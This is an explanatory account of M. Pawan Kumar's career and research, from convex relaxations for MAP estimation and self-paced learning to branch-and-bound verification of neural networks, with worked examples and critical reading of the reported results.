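# M. Pawan Kumar: career and research from Oxford Brookes to Google DeepMind

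## Doctoral work with Philip Torr at Oxford Brookes

M. Pawan Kumar is a computer scientist who works on optimisation, which means finding the choice that makes a given cost as small, or a given score as large, as possible. His problems come from computer vision and machine learning, and most of them are too hard to solve exactly in any reasonable time. His posts so far are:

- 2008: doctorate in computing, Oxford Brookes University
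- 2008: postdoctoral researcher, University of Oxford
- 2009 to 2011: postdoctoral researcher, Stanford University
- By October 2012: École Centrale Paris, as assistant professor
- By October 2015: University of Oxford, as associate professor in engineering science
- Most recently: Google DeepMind

The dates up to 2011 and the Paris job title come from Coursera's short biography, *Pawan Kumar*. The two "by" dates are when doctoral students began under him, Puneet Dokania in Paris and Pankaj Pansari at Oxford, so the actual dates may be earlier. The Oxford title comes from ELLIS Oxford's undated page, *M. Pawan Kumar*.

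Philip Torr supervised Kumar's doctorate at Oxford Brookes, a separate university in the same city as the University of Oxford. Torr's computer vision group began in 2005 and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, according to that university's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*, so Kumar studied at Brookes when the group was new. The Torr Vision Group now lists 56 graduated doctoral students, starting with Pushmeet Kohli, who also went on to Google DeepMind, and Kumar. The list also includes Carl Henrik Ek, Karteek Alahari and Chris Russell.

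Library records list Kumar's 2008 thesis, *Combinatorial and Convex Optimization for Probabilistic Models in Computer Vision*, under the surname Mudigonda. *An Analysis of Convex Relaxations for MAP Estimation* (2007), by Kumar, Kolmogorov and Torr, lists an Oxford Brookes email address for him that begins with "pkmudigonda", which shows that both names belong to the same person.

The thesis won the Sullivan prize, which the British Machine Vision Association (BMVA) gives each year to the best British doctoral thesis on computer vision. The association's newsletter, BMVA (2009), calls the award the 2008 prize, but the list of winners in BMVA's *The Sullivan Doctoral Thesis Prize* has it under 2009, probably because the newsletter uses the year of the examination and the list uses the year of the ceremony. The previous winner in the list is Kohli's thesis, on minimising energy functions with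 graph cuts, so Oxford Brookes won twice in a row.

Kumar spent the rest of 2008 at the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. His biography does not name the person he worked with there, but he wrote the papers he published under that affiliation with Torr, and they covered material from his thesis.

### Labelling an image by minimising an energy

Suppose a program has to mark every pixel of a photograph as "cow" or "background". The colour of a pixel gives some evidence about its label, and neighbouring pixels usually belong together. A random field, the kind of probabilistic model that Kumar studied, turns both considerations into costs and adds them up. For a labelling *f*, which gives pixel *a* the label *f(a)*, the total is

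E(f) = Σ θ_a(f(a)) + Σ θ_ab(f(a), f(b))

The first sum runs over single pixels and the second over pairs of neighbours. Their total is the energy, E, of the labelling. In the model, the probability of a labelling is proportional to exp(−E), so the most probable labelling is the one with the lowest energy. Finding it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation.

Trying every labelling is impractical because even an image of 30 by 30 pixels with two labels has 2^900 labellings, a number with 271 digits. The general problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

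Some energies are still easy to minimize. With two labels, a pair is submodular if the energies of the two ways of agreeing add up to no more than the energies of the two ways of disagreeing. When every pair is submodular, minimizing the energy is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points of a network. Fast exact algorithms exist for that problem.

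The two vision methods in the thesis use such cuts. One divides a video into parts that move separately, using a model that allows for parts hiding one another, changes of lighting and motion blur. Mudigonda first estimates the model with belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange summaries of which values fit best. This step works from coarse to fine to save time and memory. The program then refines the estimate with two standard procedures, α-expansion and αβ-swap. An expansion step lets any pixel switch to one chosen label, while a swap step lets pixels with either of two labels switch to the other. Both use a minimum cut to find the best set of changes.

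The other method segments objects of a known category, such as cows. Local costs alone do not capture what a cow looks like, so the thesis adds a model of the category's shape. The program matches this model to the image to draw several plausible shapes and poses, then averages over them inside an iterative estimation procedure. The averaging needs only one minimum cut, an observation that the thesis describes as not obvious. The abstract reports a significant improvement over the best existing methods for object segmentation but gives no figures, and it makes no comparison for motion segmentation.

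### Relaxations and lower bounds

Outside the easy cases, a common approach is to solve a relaxation, an easier version of the minimisation problem that allows more solutions. Every labelling allowed in the original problem is still allowed, so the relaxation's minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum and is therefore a lower bound on it.

An example with three variables shows how this can fall short. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each take the label 0 or 1, and let each pair with equal labels add a penalty of 1, with no other penalties. At least two of the variables must share a label, so the minimum total penalty is 1, which the labelling 0, 0, 1 achieves.

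The linear programming (LP) relaxation replaces each yes-or-no choice with a share between 0 and 1, so variable *a* may be half 0 and half 1. Each pair of variables also gets a table of four shares, one for each combination of labels, whose rows and columns must add up to the shares of the two variables. One solution sets every variable to one half and gives each pair's table one half on (0,1), one half on (1,0) and zero on the two combinations where the labels agree. The rows and columns add up correctly, and the total cost is 0.

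So the LP gives a valid but loose lower bound of 0, while the true minimum is 1. The relaxation checks each pair separately, so it allows tables that are consistent individually but impossible together, because if *a* differs from *b* and *b* differs from *c*, then *a* and *c* must agree.

By 2006 there were several alternatives that might improve on the LP relaxation. A quadratic program (QP) allows products of variables in the objective. A second-order cone program (SOCP) keeps the objective linear but allows certain curved constraints, where an LP has only flat ones. Semidefinite programs were accurate but became impractical once the number of variables times the number of labels passed about a thousand, and SOCPs were a substitute that needed less computation. Pradeep Ravikumar and John Lafferty had proposed a QP for MAP estimation. In 2006, Kumar, Torr and Andrew Zisserman extended an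 SOCP by Masakazu Muramatsu and Tsunehisa Suzuki from two labels to any number. Curved constraints are more flexible than flat ones, so it was natural to expect tighter bounds from them.

### Why the linear program wins

The main theoretical result of the thesis is that the expectation was wrong for a large class of these relaxations, including Kumar's own. The proofs are in Kumar, Kolmogorov and Torr (2009), *An Analysis of Convex Relaxations for MAP Estimation of Discrete MRFs*, where MRF stands for Markov random field. Vladimir Kolmogorov was then at University College London. Kumar and colleagues note that the shorter 2007 conference version received an honourable mention for the outstanding student paper award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

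Relaxation A dominates relaxation B if, for every choice of costs, the minimum of A is at least as high as the minimum of B. A strictly dominates B if its minimum is also higher for at least one choice of costs. Both minima are at or below the true minimum, so the higher one is always the better bound.

To see why the LP dominates, let x_a be 1 if variable *a* takes a particular label and −1 if it does not, define x_b likewise for a label of its neighbour *b*, and let X_ab be the product x_a x_b. The energy term for that pair of labels is then multiplied by (1 + x_a + x_b + X_ab)/4, which is 1 when both labels are chosen and 0 otherwise. The problem is hard because each x must be exactly 1 or −1 and X_ab must equal the product. All the relaxations let x range between −1 and 1, but they differ in how tightly they tie X_ab to x_a and x_b.

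The SOCP of Muramatsu and Suzuki, in the form without extra constraints, demands

(x_a + x_b)²/2 − 1 ≤ X_ab ≤ 1 − (x_a − x_b)²/2

From the LP's rule that the tables have to add up, and that no share is negative, Kumar and colleagues derive

|x_a + x_b| − 1 ≤ X_ab ≤ 1 − |x_a − x_b|

Both x_a + x_b and x_a − x_b lie between −2 and 2. For any number *t* in that range, t²/2 is at most |t|, so the LP's interval for X_ab always lies inside the SOCP's. The SOCP therefore allows every solution that the LP allows, and the LP's minimum cannot be lower than the SOCP's.

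A single pair of variables shows the difference. Suppose the combination (0,0) has a potential of 1 and every other combination has a potential of 0, so the true minimum energy is 0. With x_a = x_b = −1/2 for the label 0, the SOCP lets X_ab fall to −1/2, which makes the weight on the (0,0) potential −1/8. The bound is then negative even though none of the potentials are. At the same point, the LP keeps X_ab at 0 or above, so the weight can't be negative, and the bound is 0, which is exact. The gap is wider in the paper's own two-variable example, where the LP bound is 6 but the SOCP allows a solution with an energy of 2.

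The LP strictly dominates the QP of Ravikumar and Lafferty as well as the SOCP, because the QP and the SOCP always have the same minimum. For fixed x, the SOCP's cost is lowest when each X_ab is at the bottom of its interval if its cost coefficient is positive and at the top if it is negative. Substituting those values into the SOCP's cost gives the cost of the QP, term by term.

The one possible defence of the QP was that it came with a guarantee. Its inventors had shown that if each variable takes a label at random, with probability equal to the label's share, the expected energy exceeds the true minimum by at most a quarter of the sum of the absolute pairwise costs. Kumar and colleagues proved the same guarantee for the LP and the SOCP. In the three-variable example, the pairwise costs add up to 6, so the permitted excess is 1.5. Randomly rounding the LP solution there means choosing each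 variable's label by a coin toss. Each pair agrees half the time, so the expected energy is 1.5, which is 0.5 above the minimum of 1.

Domination concerns only bounds, so a dominated relaxation can still lead to a better labelling after rounding, as the paper acknowledges, although one may then suspect the rounding method. The theorem as stated does not cover the version of the SOCP that Kumar had published in 2006, which also included linear constraints known as triangular inequalities. This exception does little to help the SOCP, since the same constraints can be added to the LP, and the extended LP strictly dominates the extended SOCP.

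The result covers many relaxations besides these two. Each second-order cone constraint involves a set of neighbouring pairs of variables, which form the edges of a graph. If every constraint's graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, the LP dominates the relaxation, however large the trees are. This is plausible because Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan had already shown that the LP is exact on a tree, so adding another valid constraint cannot improve it. Kumar and colleagues gave a different proof because theirs also covers some loops, such as those with an even number of variables and pairwise costs that all have the same sign.

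### Two tighter relaxations

The proof does not cover general loops. The three-variable example is a frustrated loop, meaning that it has an odd number of pairs that are not submodular. MAP estimation with two labels can be solved exactly if there are no frustrated loops, so a better relaxation can help when these loops are present. Kumar and colleagues proposed two relaxations that keep all the constraints of the LP and add curved ones.

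SOCP-C adds constraints on loops, or cycles. For three variables the constraint comes from elementary algebra. If three numbers are each 1 or −1, the square of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their three products. The relaxation requires

(x_a + x_b + x_c)² ≤ 3 + 2(X_ab + X_bc + X_ac)

The LP's solution in the example has every x at 0 and, for equal labels, every X at −1. This makes the left side of the constraint 0 and the right side −3, so the constraint rules the solution out. The three X values must add up to at least −1.5. The energy here is (3 + their sum)/2, so the bound rises from 0 to 0.75. The paper's worked example has the same three numbers shifted up by 3, with a true minimum of 4, an LP bound of 3 and an SOCP-C bound of 3.75. The journal paper is theoretical, and its only numerical evidence comes from small constructed cases like this one.

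Still, SOCP-C's curved constraints may be unnecessary. Mathematicians already had linear constraints for loops, called cycle inequalities. In the example, these require the three X values to add up to at least −1, which gives a bound of 1, the true minimum. Kumar and colleagues believed that the LP with cycle inequalities strictly dominates SOCP-C in general, but said they knew of no proof.

The case for curved constraints is stronger with SOCP-Q, which includes the cycle inequalities and adds constraints on cliques, groups of variables that are all neighbours of one another. The paper gives a fractional solution on four such variables that satisfies the LP's constraints and every cycle inequality but violates the constraints of SOCP-Q.

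The new relaxations would be of little use for images without a way to solve them at scale. Kumar and Torr (2008) reported in *Efficiently Solving Convex Relaxations for MAP Estimation* that general-purpose solvers of the time ran out of memory at a few hundred variables, even on the plain LP. They built on tree-reweighted message passing, a method that Wainwright and others had introduced and Kolmogorov had improved. It divides the problem's costs among many trees and minimises each tree exactly. The trees need not agree on the labels, so the combined minimum is a lower bound, and the algorithm shifts costs between trees to raise it. On the three-variable example, the bound can never exceed 0, because 0 is the LP's minimum.

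Kumar and Torr added short loops and small cliques to the scheme. Their algorithm takes one loop at a time, solves the small problem there with a standard solver and updates the trees that touch it. The bound never decreases, which guarantees convergence, though only to an approximate solution of the relaxation. The algorithm then chooses a label for each variable in turn.

Kumar and Torr tested the algorithms on 100 random grids of 30 by 30 variables with two labels. Each variable had four neighbours in 50 of the grids and eight in the other 50. All the grids contained non-submodular pairs, a setting where Kolmogorov had found that his own method did considerably worse than ordinary belief propagation. On the four-neighbour grids they tried cycle inequalities and SOCP-C, with constraints on all loops of four variables. On the eight-neighbour grids they tried cycle inequalities on loops of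 three and SOCP-Q on cliques of four. The extra constraints gave better results than the tree method alone, and the new algorithms beat belief propagation every time. Kumar and Torr also reported favourable comparisons with several standard methods on a real segmentation task.

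## Stanford and École Centrale Paris: learning from incomplete labels

Kumar's work on relaxations took the costs of a labelling as given. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, he turned to learning a model's parameters from examples, particularly those with incomplete labels. He did this work with Daphne Koller and Ben Packer.

He continued this work as an assistant professor at École Centrale Paris, an engineering school. According to Coursera, he belonged to its Center for Visual Computing and to GALEN, a team at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. He had arrived by June 2012, when *Modeling Latent Variable Uncertainty for Loss-based Learning* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2012) gave a Paris address for him. *Entropy-based Latent Structured Output Prediction* (Bouchacourt, Nowozin and Kumar, 2016) still lists him at CentraleSupélec, the school's name after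 a merger, but it was written for a 2015 conference. The Paris post probably ended in 2015, since he was at Oxford by October of that year.

The Stanford and Paris groups kept working together. Inria's *Focus on a joint research project* describes a project that Koller and Nikos Paragios of GALEN led from 2012 to 2014 on learning from noisy, incomplete or unevenly labelled data. Koller then left Stanford to run Coursera, the online course company. Kumar and Paragios taught a course on Coursera about artificial vision, and the Center for Visual Computing reported about 15,000 enrolments.

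### Why training gets stuck

Suppose a program has to learn to tell deer from elephants, using photographs labelled only with the name of the animal. The model describes an animal by the features inside a box around it. The training data do not record where the box should be, so its position is a latent variable. Drawing the boxes by hand would be expensive.

A latent support vector machine (latent SVM) gives every combination of an image *x*, a category *y* and a box *h* a score w·Φ(x, y, h). Here Φ is a list of features measured in the box, and the weights *w* are what the program learns. It predicts the category and box with the highest score. The training loss for example *i* is

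f_i(w) = max over y, h of [w·Φ(x_i, y, h) + Δ(y_i, y)] − max over h of w·Φ(x_i, y_i, h)

where Δ is 0 for the right category and 1 for a wrong one. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights.

If someone supplied the correct boxes, the second maximum would disappear and the problem would be convex, so every local minimum would also be a global one. With the second maximum, there can be many local minima, some much worse than others.

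The standard algorithm, the concave-convex procedure (CCCP), alternates between two steps. It sets each latent variable to the value that scores highest under the current weights, then treats these guesses as correct and solves the resulting convex problem for new weights. Neither step can make the objective worse, but the initial weights are poor, so many of the early guesses are too. If the box for a deer contains mostly grass, the next weights will associate grass with deer, and the same box will score higher in the next round.

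One remedy is to run the algorithm many times from random starting values and keep the best result, but this is slow. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed another in 2009, curriculum learning, which starts training on easy examples and adds harder ones later. However, someone has to rank the examples first, and an image that looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm.

### Letting the losses set the order

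In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed using the model's own losses to decide which examples are easy. They gave each example a variable v_i, which is 1 if the example counts in the current round and 0 if it does not, and minimised

r(w) + Σ v_i f_i(w) − (1/K) Σ v_i

over both *w* and *v*. The first term is the penalty on large weights. The last term rewards the program for including examples, since otherwise it could reduce the losses to zero by including none.

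For fixed weights, including example *i* changes the objective by f_i − 1/K, where f_i is the example's loss. The best choice is therefore to include only examples whose loss is below 1/K. Lowering K raises this threshold, so harder examples are included.

Take three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and hold the losses fixed for simplicity:

| Threshold 1/K | K | Losses of the examples used | Change in the objective |
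|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 and 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 | −3.6 |

At the first threshold, adding the second example would raise the objective by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the program leaves it out. In real training, the weights and therefore the losses change after every selection. An example that was too hard at first may become easy once the model has learned from similar ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore call a set of examples "easy" if one choice of weights can fit them all.

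The full algorithm begins with two rounds of CCCP on all the data to get rough initial weights. It sets K so that the first selection includes more than half of the examples, then repeats these steps:

1. Fill in the latent variables with the values that score highest under the current weights.
2. Alternate between choosing the examples for fixed weights and finding the weights for fixed examples.
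3. Divide K by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30%.

The algorithm stops when every example is included and the objective no longer improves. The second step again uses a relaxation, letting each v_i take any value between 0 and 1. Unlike the linear program for MAP estimation, this relaxation is exact. For fixed weights, the objective is linear in each v_i, so either 0 or 1 is always optimal.

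The last round is ordinary CCCP on the whole dataset, so the method, like CCCP, is guaranteed to converge to a local minimum or a saddle point. There is no proof that it finds a better one than CCCP does, only experimental evidence.

### Four comparisons with the standard algorithm

Kumar and colleagues compared self-paced learning with CCCP on four tasks:

| Task | Latent variable | Test error, CCCP | Test error, self-paced | Average training time, CCCP and self-paced |
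|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object localisation | Position of the animal | 16.92% | 15.38% | 362 and 482 seconds |
| Noun phrase coreference | Links between nouns | 15.38 and 34.10 (two measures) | 14.91 and 33.93 | 1,183 and 1,080 seconds |
| Motif finding | Start of the motif | 20.25% to 35.42% | 19.65% to 32.24% | 824 and 1,287 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation of the digit | Higher for one pair of digits | Equal for the other three pairs | 18 and 53 minutes |

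The localisation data were about 45 photographs of each of six mammals, split five times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Self-paced learning reached a better objective value in all five splits. The difference in test error is tiny, because the percentages match 22 and 20 mistakes in a total of 130 test images. Test error counts only wrong categories, so it does not measure how well either method located the animals. To illustrate localisation, the paper shows a difficult deer photograph on which CCCP ends with a misplaced box and self-paced learning finds the deer. Kumar and colleagues describe this as typical.

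Coreference means grouping the nouns in a document that refer to the same thing. The experiment used 30 documents for training and 30 for testing. It combined 20 values of the constant C, which balances the losses against the penalty on weights, with two ways of scoring the groups, giving 40 comparisons. Self-paced learning reached a clearly better objective in 11 of them and a clearly worse one in 1. In the other 28, the difference was within the algorithm's tolerance.

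The motif experiment gives the strongest evidence. A motif is a short pattern in a DNA sequence, and here it helps predict whether a gene binds to a certain protein. Kumar and colleagues picked five proteins at random, with about 40,000 sequences each. They ran CCCP and self-paced learning on five splits of each protein's data from four random starts, for a total of 100 runs per method. CCCP ended with a test error of 50%, no better than chance, in 18 runs, compared with one run for self-paced learning.

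Most of those failures don't affect the average errors, which use only the best of the four starts. The two methods' averages are within 0.6 percentage points of each other for four of the proteins, while for the other, CCCP averaged 35.42% and self-paced learning 30.84%. Kumar and colleagues write that self-paced learning improved the objective for all five proteins, but their table shows a slightly worse value for the second, 106.60 against CCCP's 106.50.

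For the digits, both methods had to distinguish easily confused pairs, such as 3 and 8, while choosing among 11 possible rotations of each image. Self-paced learning found a clearly better objective in 15 runs and a worse one in 4, but took about three times as long. Modelling the rotation mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, reducing the test error by between 8% and 22%, depending on the pair.

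Self-paced learning helped mainly by protecting against an occasional very bad solution. When CCCP already worked, the method gave small gains in accuracy or none. In *Self-Paced Learning for Specific-Class Semantic Segmentation*, Kumar later applied the method to labelling every pixel of an image, using annotations of varying detail.

### Robustness, prior knowledge and overfitting

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, explained why the method can also cope with bad data. With the best v_i chosen, each example contributes min(f_i, 1/K) to the objective, apart from a constant. At a threshold of 0.5, the losses in the example above become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Small changes to the weights then don't change the third example's contribution, so a wildly wrong label can't pull the model towards it. This protection lasts only while the threshold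 is low. The 2010 algorithm ends by including every example, and wrong labels then count in full.

Relying on training loss has a drawback, because a model that has learned a false pattern gives low losses to the examples that fit it and so may select more of them. In 2015, Jiang, Meng and colleagues argued in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* that the method is prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of new data, and that it cannot use prior knowledge about the examples.

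They proposed restricting the choice of *v* with a constraint such as Σ a_i v_i ≤ c. Examples that a person wants the model to learn early get a small a_i, and the program can choose any examples that keep the sum within *c*. They also allowed partial weights. Under one scheme, an example whose loss f_i is below the threshold gets the weight 1 − f_i/threshold, so at a threshold of 1, losses of 0.2 and 0.7 give weights of 0.8 and 0.3.

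In one test, Jiang and colleagues reconstructed a 40-by-40 matrix after adding heavy noise to 40% of its entries. With a squared-error method, the average error was 9.39 without any curriculum, 0.26 with self-paced learning and 0.07 with the new method. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its curriculum was based on the noise levels the experimenters had set, which nobody would know in practice.

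A search task on about 25,000 internet videos was more realistic. On one set of 20 events, the new method scored 12.9 for mean average precision, a measure of how high relevant videos rank. Self-paced learning scored 10.8 and a fixed curriculum 10.1. On a second set, the scores were 9.2, 8.6 and 7.3. Prior knowledge helped, but self-paced learning without it still beat the fixed curriculum.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) reports that presenting training examples in easy-first, random or hard-first order worked almost equally well in standard training, but easy-first helped when training time was short or the data were noisy. Researchers now use a related idea to train language models by reinforcement learning. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) selects prompts to suit the model's current ability, because prompts it has mastered teach it little and prompts far beyond it give no useful signal.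 Self-paced learning, by contrast, keeps the easiest examples throughout. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), also on data selection for reinforcement learning, cites the 2010 paper.

### Keeping several guesses open

Self-paced learning postpones the difficult examples, but it still assigns a single value to each latent variable. The 2012 paper with Packer and Koller addresses this weakness by using two models. One predicts the category and the box. The other, needed only during training, assigns a probability to every possible box given the known category.

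If the second model gives two candidate boxes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty for a wrong box is 1, predicting the first box has an expected penalty of 0.4. Training reduces this expected penalty but also favors spreading probability across boxes, so the second model concentrates its probability where the first model predicts the category correctly and keeps it spread out elsewhere. The method also allows the penalty to depend on the true box, which an ordinary latent SVM does not.

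Kumar and colleagues tested it on the six mammals again, counting a prediction as correct only if both the category and the box were right. The error rate fell from 64.8% with a latent SVM to 47.8%. On about 2,500 photographs of people performing ten kinds of action, it fell from 93.2% to 76.1%. The gains were smaller with a milder penalty that gives credit for overlapping boxes, and for the mammals they were not statistically significant. All these figures use the setting of C that did best on the test data, so every method probably looks somewhat better than it would on new images.

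### Doctoral students

Puneet Dokania worked in Paris under Kumar and Paragios and defended his thesis in May 2016. The thesis, *High-Order Inference, Ranking, and Regularization Path for Structured SVM* (Dokania, 2016), extends the energies from Kumar's own doctorate from pairs of variables to larger groups. A group adds less to the energy if it contains fewer different labels, and an algorithm based on graph cuts finds a labelling whose energy is guaranteed to be within a certain factor of the minimum. Dokania applied it to removing noise from images and estimating depth from two views.

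The thesis also covers ranking, where the aim is to put relevant images near the top of a list. It also presents a way to find near-optimal models for all values of a constant like C without retraining for each one. An appendix returns to latent variables in the alignment of medical scans, where the training data show the tissues but not the deformation that maps one scan onto another.

The other student, Pritish Mohapatra, was at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, where C. V. Jawahar supervised him jointly with Kumar. Inria reports that GALEN continued its research on incomplete data with IIIT after Koller left Stanford. Jawahar and Kumar also supervised a master's thesis there, Behl (2015), *Optimizing Average Precision using Weakly Supervised Data*.

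Mohapatra finished in December 2021, long after Kumar had left Paris. In *Optimization for and by Machine Learning*, Mohapatra (2021) first presents a faster way to train classifiers with very many categories. The second subject is ranking measures such as average precision, which are hard to optimise because they depend on the whole list. Mohapatra identifies a class of these measures that can be handled efficiently by a divide-and-conquer algorithm similar to the sorting method quicksort.

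The third subject is rounding relaxations, where researchers usually have to design a rule by hand. Mohapatra trained a neural network to do the rounding without any correct labellings to learn from, and tested it on artificial problems and image segmentation.

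## The OVAL group at Oxford and the verification of neural networks

Kumar had joined Oxford's Department of Engineering Science by October 2015. ELLIS Oxford also lists him as a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) gives both Oxford and the institute as his affiliations, so he was affiliated with the institute by 2018, when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

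The department's Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL) group designs and analyses optimisation algorithms. Its work includes training deep networks with full or partial labels and verifying neural networks, according to the University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)*. The university does not name a founder or leader there, so it is uncertain whether Kumar set up the group.

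It is also uncertain which of his younger co-authors were his doctoral students. Rudy Bunel and Alessandro De Palma worked with him in Engineering Science, and Jingyue Lu was in the Department of Statistics. All three wrote papers on verification with Kumar, but Philip Torr was a co-author too, and authorship alone doesn't show who supervised them. Pankaj Pansari is the only Oxford student Kumar clearly supervised.

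### What a verifier has to prove

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing can't do this, because the set usually contains too many inputs to try. Bunel and colleagues cite Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. They argue that deep networks have rarely been used where safety is critical because people regard their behaviour as unpredictable, and they give self-driving cars as an application that would need verification.

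A later paper, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), puts more weight on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers had proposed several defences that others then broke, so a proof would be worth more than another untested defence. Several authors made these arguments jointly, and neither the papers nor Kumar's ELLIS profile contains a statement by him alone on AI safety or risk.

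Formally, a verifier receives a network *f*, a set of inputs *C* and a property *P*, and has to establish that

x ∈ C implies P(f(x))

For an image *a*, *C* might contain every image whose pixel values each differ from those of *a* by at most a small amount ε. *P* would then require the correct label to score higher than all the others.

An extra layer can turn such a property into a single number. To compare two labels, the layer subtracts the wrong label's score from the correct one's. To compare several, it takes the smallest of these differences. The property holds if the minimum of this number over *C* is positive, and any input in *C* that makes it negative is a counterexample. Verification therefore becomes a minimisation problem, and a positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove the property.

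The difficulty comes from ReLUs, common units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU therefore has two phases. If the phases were known, the network would be linear and the problem would be a linear program. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 combinations of phases, and the general problem is NP-hard.

### Three ways to bound a small network

Take the network

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

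for *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose that the property to prove is f(x) > 0. The two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of *x*, so the true minimum is 0.5. A verifier has no such shortcut in a large network and must work from bounds on the separate units.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, finds the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is inconclusive because it allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, although one requires x = 1 and the other requires x = −1.

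Splitting the inputs at zero removes the conflict. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0, and f(x) is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, which proves the property.

A tighter relaxation proves it without a split. If a ReLU's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the relaxation lets the output *r* be anything that satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

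On a graph, these three lines form a triangle containing the bent line of the ReLU. Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so the outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to at most 1 for every *x*, which again gives a lower bound of 0.5.

The triangle relaxation can also be too loose, because it treats each ReLU separately. In 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the two ReLUs cancel, so the output is always 0.25. But at x = 0, the relaxation allows the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.25. Splitting at zero fixes the phase of each ReLU and makes the bound exact.

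### Earlier verifiers as branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, then uses bounds to settle each part or split it again. For verification, it discards any part with a positive lower bound and stops if it finds a counterexample. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until the phase of every ReLU is fixed and only linear programs remain. It can therefore settle every property, given enough time.

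The main theoretical contribution of Bunel and colleagues was to show that existing verifiers were already branch-and-bound methods, although their inventors had presented them as methods from formal logic. A branch-and-bound method needs a way to choose the next part of the problem, a rule for splitting it and a way to compute bounds. Describing each verifier in these terms allowed Bunel and colleagues to compare the verifiers' choices and replace the weaker ones.

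Reluplex, by Guy Katz and colleagues, looks for a counterexample by repairing an inconsistent one. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between −2 and 2 and the output

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

where the property to prove is y > −5. Starting with every value at 0, Reluplex forces *y* to −5 by setting the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, although their inputs are still 0. It repairs the second ReLU by changing its input to 4, which requires both x₁ and x₂ to be −2. The first ReLU now has an input of −4 but an output of 1, so it needs repair in turn. When the program has repaired a ReLU too often, it splits the problem into that unit's two phases.

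If the linear constraints alone have no solution, Reluplex can discard the part. This is a bounding step, but its relaxation is weak because it limits a ReLU's output from above only by the constant *u*, whereas the triangle relaxation uses a sloping line. In the example with one input, it gives a bound of −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic.

Planet, by Rüdiger Ehlers, uses the triangle. It fixes the phases of ReLUs one at a time and checks whether a counterexample is still possible, but it has no rule for choosing which ReLU to fix first. It also builds its triangles only once. After a split, the ranges of many units shrink, so new triangles would be smaller and give better bounds.

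Another approach is mixed-integer programming, which gives each ReLU a yes-or-no variable for its phase and leaves the search to general-purpose software. Bunel and colleagues show that letting these variables take fractional values gives exactly the triangle relaxation. The linear program in Kumar's doctoral work came from the same step, but its variables represented labels instead of phases.

Their own best method, BaBSB, recomputes the triangles for every part and splits the range of an input instead of a ReLU. To choose the input, it tries every possible split with a fast but loose bound by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, then makes the split with the best result.

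They tested BaBSB on 188 properties of networks from ACAS, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex, the best earlier method, settled 149 of the properties (79.26%) within the two-hour limit. BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour and reached Reluplex's total about a hundred times faster.

BaBSB took 1.81 seconds for each part of the problem, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer parts because its bounds were better. On 20 of the properties, choosing carefully which input to split reduced the number of parts by a factor of about ten. Recomputing the triangles also helped a great deal, since a version that used Planet's method of splitting ReLUs still clearly beat Planet.

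Some of the new methods' advantage may come from their solver for linear programs. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver that may be faster than the free one that Reluplex and Planet used. The other tests also gave weaker evidence for the new methods. On 500 properties of a smaller network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods finished within about ten seconds, so there was little to improve. On 27 new networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, no method settled more than half of the properties.

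### Choosing which ReLU to split

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) extended the earlier paper with BaBSR, a method that splits ReLUs instead of inputs and estimates which split will improve the bound most. Splitting inputs works for an aircraft system with five inputs, but even a small image of a digit has 784. Trying a split on each one takes too long, and halving the range of one pixel changes little.

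The estimate depends partly on how loose the triangle is. At an input of zero, its top edge lies −ul/(u − l) above the true output. This gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 but only about 0.09 for a range from −0.1 to 1, so splitting a unit with the second range would gain less. BaBSR multiplies the gap by an estimate of the unit's effect on the final output and combines the product with a term for the unit's bias, a constant added to its input. It scores all the ReLUs in one backward pass through the network and splits the one with the highest score.

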